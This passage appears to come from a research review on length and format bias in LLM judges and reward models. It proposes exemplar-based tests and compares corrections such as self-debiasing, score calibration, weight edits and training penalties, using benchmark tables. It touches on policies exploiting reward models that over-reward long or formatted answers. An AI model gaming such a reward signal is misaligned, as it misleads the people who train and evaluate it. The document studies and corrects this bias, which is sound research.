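The test needs two sets of exemplars, equal in number and used with the same scoring method. In the one-directional set, the better answer is always shorter. In the balanced set, it is shorter in half of the exemplars and longer in the other half, so length does not predict the label. The same language model should write every answer, good and bad, so that authorship does not predict the label either.

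After each set, the tester runs the model on four kinds of pairs:

- a good answer against a padded, worse one
- a complete answer against a version with necessary steps cut out
- two versions with the same content at different lengths
- a good answer in prose against a worse answer in list form, equal in length

Soumik has already shown that pairs with a truncated answer work, since all five judges in that comparison picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of them, including the judges with no preference for expanded answers. The list pairs test whether exemplars about length also reduce a bias they don't cover.

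These are the scores to expect from four imaginary judges after the one-directional exemplars:

| What the judge does | Worse answer padded | Worse answer cut short | Same content: longer version wins | Worse answer a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content, with 85% accuracy | 85% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Judges content in 60% of pairs, otherwise picks the shorter | 91% | 51% | 30% | 71% |
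| Rejects repetition, otherwise guesses | 100% | 50% | 0–50% | 50% |

PreferenceHack's length split contains only padded pairs, and on these the judge that evaluates content ranks last of the four. Pairs with a truncated answer separate it from the other three by at least 34 points, so about 100 pairs of each kind would be enough to tell them apart. Same-content pairs are less decisive, because a judge has good reason to prefer the shorter version if the other is longer because it repeats itself.

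A judge with a strong bias toward long answers will get nearly all the truncated pairs right before it sees any exemplars, so a fall from that level indicates over-correction. If the exemplars raise accuracy by 77 points on padded pairs and lower it by 77 points on truncated ones, they have shifted the judge's length preference and taught it nothing about content. Ahmad and colleagues explain the effect of unbalanced "Yes" and "No" exemplars in a similar way, as a constant added to the judge's score for "Yes". The tester should also keep the sign of the difference between the two accuracies. Bu and colleagues take the absolute value of a similar measure, so equal biases toward short and long answers give the same result.

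The balanced exemplars would then show where any improvement came from. A judge that learned about content should improve with either set, but one that relied on length should lose most of its gain when length stops predicting the label. Losing the gain wouldn't prove that the judge relied on length, since the balanced set is also harder to learn from. When Si and colleagues changed half of their exemplars so that only the meaning of the text fitted the labels, the share of cases in which the tuned GPT-3 followed meaning rose from 59.1% to 68.5% on average, so even clear exemplars had a limited effect.

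The list pairs are informative mainly if the judge's score on them rises. A judge that does better on lists after seeing only exemplars about length has probably learned something broader than a length rule. If its score stays the same, it may still have learned to judge summaries well but failed to apply this to lists.

An easier version of the test needs no new data, because RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs already cover both directions. Anyone with Qwen2.5-VL-7B could run it on both kinds of pair, before and after steering it with PreferenceHack's length exemplars. If accuracy rose on the hard pairs and held steady on the easy ones, that would be the first real evidence that the exemplars had taught the model to ignore length.

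## How do exemplars compare with other ways of correcting the bias?

Asking a recent LLM judge to check its own verdict for the bias is worth trying before exemplars, because it needs no labelled pairs. A developer with a scalar reward model can edit the model's last layer, which takes about as many labelled pairs as steering, or retrain the model if tens of thousands of pairs are available. These recommendations are tentative, because none of the papers discussed here compares exemplars with any of these alternatives on the same length or format pairs. Several of the papers use both the easy and the hard pairs of RM-Bench, which can show whether a correction removed a preference or reversed it.

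### Asking the judge to check itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests two corrections that need only a description of the bias. One is a warning in the judge's prompt. The other is self-debiasing, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of the named bias, and decides again. The paper compares both with an external critic, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases, including length but not format. Each test has 500 samples based on school mathematics problems.

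| Judge | Bias | No correction | Warning | Self-debiasing | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Format | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Format | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Format | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

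Self-debiasing raised accuracy in all six rows. The gain was largest for Gemma 4 on length, with 76 more of the 500 verdicts correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b gained less because they made few errors to begin with. The warning lowered accuracy in five of the six rows, but by no more than one percentage point, which could be chance. The warning worked much better against invented citations, where it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. The external critic helped with length but made all three judges slightly worse on format, which was not in its training data.

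Most of the gain on length came from naming the bias rather than from giving the judge a second look. When the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict, without naming one, it scored 94.8%, barely above its original 94.0%. The judge may therefore simply be switching to the shorter answer when length bias is named. Neither test would reveal this, because the format test contains only conflict pairs and the length test appears to as well. The risk is probably smaller in mathematics, where a judge can check the calculation, than in questions that have no single correct answer.

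The method also requires two more judge calls per verdict, and these results don't show how it affects accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### Subtracting the effect of length from the score

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. It treats each score r as the sum of a part q that reflects quality and a part b that depends only on the answer's length L:

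$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(L), \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \hat{b}(L)$$

To estimate b at 300 words, the method fits a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest to 300. Repeating this at every length produces a curve, so the correction can shrink where extra words stop raising the score. The method needs a collection of scored answers but no labels.

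Suppose that 100-word answers typically score 1.0 and 300-word answers typically score 2.2. The table applies the correction to two pairs of answers.

| Answer | Words | Score | Typical score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: correct and brief | 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Pair 1: wrong and padded | 300 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Pair 2: thin | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pair 2: full explanation | 300 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

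The correction fixes the first pair but may get the second wrong. If 0.5 of the 1.2-point rise in typical scores came from better content, only 0.7 is bias. Subtracting 0.7 from the full explanation's lead of 1.0 would have left it ahead by 0.3. The method can't separate bias from better content because it uses only scores and lengths.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares calibration on RM-Bench with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and with its own method, CIRM, which edits the model's neurons. The gap is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy.

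| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | +41.0 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | +32.8 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | +2.6 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | +38.6 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | +38.6 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | +22.8 |
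| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | +39.9 |

Calibration almost closed the gap for GRM-gemma2-2B, but it made FsfairX prefer plain answers instead of elaborate ones. A tester who used only the hard pairs would have reported a 30-point improvement. Accuracy on the normal pairs fell by 1.3 and 1.6 points, so calibration only slightly damaged the models' judgment of content.

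The crude fixed penalty reduced the gap for both models without lowering normal accuracy. For FsfairX, it also gave the highest average over all three kinds of pair, 73.0% compared with 71.3% for both calibration and no correction. It is therefore a baseline that more elaborate methods should have to beat.

*One Bias After Another* raises another objection to calibration, which is that the curve pools answers to many prompts. Hard questions might get long answers with low scores, while easy questions get short answers with high scores. The pooled curve could then be flat even if the reward model scored the longer answer higher on every question, and calibration would change nothing. This matters for best-of-N sampling, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

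### Editing a trained reward model

A scalar reward model's last step is a weighted sum, r = w · h + b, where h is the model's internal state after reading the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose h had only two numbers, the first rising with length and the second with correctness, and the weights were (2, 3). Changing the weights to (0, 3) would remove the effect of length. In a real model h has thousands of numbers, and length corresponds to a direction d that combines many of them. The edit is then

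$$w' = w - \alpha\,\frac{w \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

With α = 1, the direction has no effect on the last layer's output. With α = 1.5, the weights in the example become (−1, 3), and the model penalises length instead. The edited model runs as fast as before. Three recent methods use this idea, and they differ mainly in how they find d and choose α.

*One Bias After Another* finds the direction from pairs of correct solutions to math problems. It subtracts the average internal state for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones. Since both solutions are correct, nobody has to label which is better. The paper removes the direction from h rather than w, which gives the same score because the last step is linear.

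The paper tested the edit by pairing an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise or verbose. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. After the edit, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%, so the model's apparent skill had come entirely from length. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI had the opposite bias, scoring 81.2% with concise solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. The edit raised its score with verbose solutions to 75.5% and barely changed its score with concise ones, which was 81.9%. Exemplars in which the shorter answer always wins would probably have made this model's bias worse. The same edit works for both kinds of bias because it removes the direction instead of pushing against it.

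The edit lowered general accuracy slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% on average over five models on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. An edit using a direction built from similar prompts also reduced length bias in best-of-N sampling, with 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than calibration achieved.

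A direction learned from mathematics doesn't always suit other material. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model but rose from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The paper treats this rise as expected, because the Skywork model had penalised verbose solutions in mathematics. But on RewardBench 2 the model already tended to score longer answers higher, so the edit moved the correlation further from zero. The higher correlation could still be right if the longer answers were better. It is safer to build the direction from the kind of answers the model will score.

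### Edits that learn from labelled mistakes

HARVE is the closest equivalent to exemplars for scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues take labelled pairs in which one answer has a known flaw, keep those where the model prefers the flawed answer, and average the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers. They do this for the three or four flaws the model handles worst and remove the resulting directions from w. The training set has about 157 pairs, or roughly 20 for each of eight flaws, and they use about 80 more to choose α. PreferenceHack supplies a similar number of exemplars, 80 for each split.

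Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by more than 20 points on average. On the other flaws, it rose for five of the eight reward models and fell by up to 1.9 points for the other three. The good and flawed answers in the labelled pairs were about equally long, so none of the pairs concerned length, yet accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs also rose. The paper's text gives an average gain of 2.4 points on those hard pairs, but the scores in its table average 56.4% before the edit and 61.7% after it, a gain of 5.3 points. Half of the 5.3-point gain comes from one model, RM-Mistral-7B, which rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. The edit also lowered accuracy in some subjects. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy doubled on hard chat pairs, from 31.8% to 64.3%, but fell on mathematics, from 36.2% to 28.9%.

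The values of α, which range from 1.1 to 2.5 across the eight models, are a reason for caution because any value above 1 reverses the model's response to the flawed directions instead of removing it. For RM-Mistral-7B, α was 2.5, so the edited model penalises those features 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward them. If the feature were length, a bonus of 0.006 per word would become a penalty of 0.009. Such a reversal could lower accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs, but the paper doesn't report that accuracy.

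BiasReducer needs far more data, but it lets a developer reuse the same edits on new datasets. Liu and colleagues prepare an edit for each of seven features, including length, verbosity and formatting. They train a small network on about 54,000 preference pairs, with a separate output to track each feature. The training uses measured differences, such as word counts, and answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. They then find the direction in h that varies with each output. They use another 13,000 pairs to find how strong each edit can be before accuracy on those pairs drops by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects up to four edits without using labels, by checking which features most affect the scores.

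Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Two kinds of additional training gained less on all three tests, and the better of them reached 56.8% on the hard pairs. The edit also made answers lengthen less during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one.

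The limit on lost accuracy is a sensible safeguard, but the main results include no general benchmark to measure how much accuracy is actually lost. RM-Bench's hard pairs and Arena-StyleConflict are also conflict pairs, so results on them can't rule out over-correction.

Both papers tested RM-Mistral-7B on the hard pairs and started from nearly the same score, so the two editing methods can be roughly compared on that model. HARVE raised the score by 20.7 points and BiasReducer by 10.7. On GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, BiasReducer gained more (5.2 points, against 3.6 for HARVE), so HARVE isn't better in general. The two papers' starting scores for that model differ by 4 points, so their test conditions were probably not identical.

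CIRM changes the model at an earlier stage. It uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. It then holds those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values while the model runs. In one example about why leaves change colour, FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long, formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" and −3.05 to a short, correct one. With CIRM, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, which put the correct answer ahead.

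Few verdicts changed like this. RewardBench accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points for both reward models, and the gap on RM-Bench shrank by 2.4 points for one and grew by 1.3 for the other. CIRM therefore does almost no harm to general accuracy, but largely because it has so little effect. Its effect on the bias toward bold text is unknown, because there were too few pairs to measure it. Every score on the RewardBench pairs in which the better answer has less bold text is either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that there were only about three such pairs.

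### Retraining with a penalty for the bias

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early method that builds the correction into training. Like ALBM, it has separate outputs for length and quality, but developers discard the length output after training. In Bu and colleagues' comparison, it overcorrected and lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points.

A correlation captures only straight-line relations, and the relation between reward and length often flattens out. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relation. They add a small classifier that looks at the difference between the internal states for two answers and guesses which answer is longer. The reward model's training loss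 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\hat{I}$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second, Î, is the average log-probability that the classifier gives the true label, minus the average it gives labels taken at random from the same batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier gives the true one a probability of 0.9, Î is about 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, Î is 0. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier gets less information about the label.

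Li and colleagues tested format bias by contaminating a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, following the recipe Zhang and colleagues used to create such a bias deliberately. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these rates fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, an almost complete correction, although a bias planted with identical answers is probably easier to remove than one that developed naturally. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the easiest part of RewardBench and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points on the other three parts.

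The effect on length was much smaller, with the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench falling only from 0.533 to 0.468. In a separate experiment, a penalty on length raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 39.9% to 44.3%, while accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.7% on the easy pairs and from 72.8% to 72.4% on the normal pairs. This is a small but real improvement, because the model became less biased and lost little accuracy when the better answer was the more elaborate one.

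Li and colleagues also found that a correction that ranks finished answers well can still be a poor training signal. The fixed length penalty did well on RM-Bench, but they also trained a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B with each of several reward signals and tested it on nine benchmarks of knowledge and skill. The policy averaged 66.2% with their reward model and 61.4% with the fixed penalty.

### When exemplars are the practical choice

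Exemplars suit a developer who has just found a new bias, has few labelled pairs and can't pay for training. Suppose an LLM judge favours answers that end with a warm offer of further help. The developer could write eight exemplars in an afternoon. A calibration curve would need a way to measure warmth, BiasReducer has no edit for this bias, and retraining would need thousands of new pairs.

Self-debiasing is quicker still, because one sentence describes this bias well enough. Exemplars have the advantage when the developer can recognise a bias but struggles to describe it, such as a tone that experts find evasive. They are also an option when a judge doesn't follow written instructions. However, the prompt for the small judges on PreferenceHack already told them to ignore length, and adding eight exemplars improved them only slightly. Steering had a larger effect, but it requires an open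 model. For a scalar reward model, the same labelled pairs would be better used for an edit like HARVE's, since an ordinary scalar model isn't trained to use exemplars.

Corrections that need no labels to apply save less labelling than they first appear to, because the developer still needs labels to test them. Testing any correction takes labelled pairs in both directions, probably a hundred or more of each.

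The amount of computation matters too if the judge will supply rewards for training. Eight exemplars with two 300-token answers each add 4,800 tokens to every prompt, or 480 million over 100,000 comparisons, unless the system stores the processed exemplars. Self-debiasing also multiplies the number of calls. An edited reward model needs no extra computation when it runs, so exemplars in the prompt make more sense for occasional grading, or as a stopgap while collecting enough data for an edit or retraining.

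In the table, "none" in the last column means that the papers discussed here contain no length or format test on which both the method and exemplars were tried.

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed and what changes | Measured effect on the bias | Effect on general accuracy (points) | Length or format test shared with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars in the prompt | 8 pairs | Prompt only | PreferenceHack length: 1% to 9%, 14% to 23% | RewardBench: +2.6, −7.2 | PreferenceHack, with steering |
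| Exemplars for steering | Up to 80 pairs | Model internals; activations change | PreferenceHack length: 1% to 78%, 14% to 49% | RewardBench: about +5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PreferenceHack, with prompting |
| Warning in the prompt | None | Prompt only | Length: −1.0 to +1.2 points; format: −0.8 to −0.4 | Not measured | None (other biases only) |
| Self-debiasing | None | Prompt only; extra calls | Length: +0.8 to +15.2 points; format: +0.8 to +4.4 | Not measured | None (other biases only) |
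| Fixed length penalty | None | Scores and lengths; scores change | RM-Bench gap: 41 to 33, 39 to 23 | RM-Bench normal pairs: +0.1, +1.4 | None |
| Post-hoc Reward Calibration | None | Scores and lengths; scores change | RM-Bench gap: 41 to 3, 39 to −20 | RM-Bench normal pairs: −1.3, −1.6 | None |
| Projection (*One Bias After Another*) | Correct answers in two lengths | Model internals; final state changes | Accuracy with verbose correct answers: 56% to 76% in one model | RewardBench 2: −0.8 | None |
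| HARVE | About 240 pairs | Weights; last layer changes | RM-Bench hard pairs: +5.3 points | Flaws not targeted: −1.9 to +4.4 | None |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 pairs | Weights; last layer changes | RM-Bench hard pairs: +8.3 points | Loss capped on validation pairs | None |
| CIRM | 500 pairs | Model internals; under 2% of neurons change | RM-Bench gap: 41 to 39, 39 to 40 | RewardBench: +0.2, +0.1 | None |
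| ODIN's design, as Bu and colleagues tested it | Full training set | Training; all weights change | Gap between longer- and shorter-preferred pairs: 45 to −6 | Overall accuracy: −4.3 | None |
| Mutual-information penalty | About 72,000 pairs | Training; all weights change | Bold text: 89% to 51%; lists: 93% to 52% | Parts of RewardBench: −5.3 to +8.7 | None |
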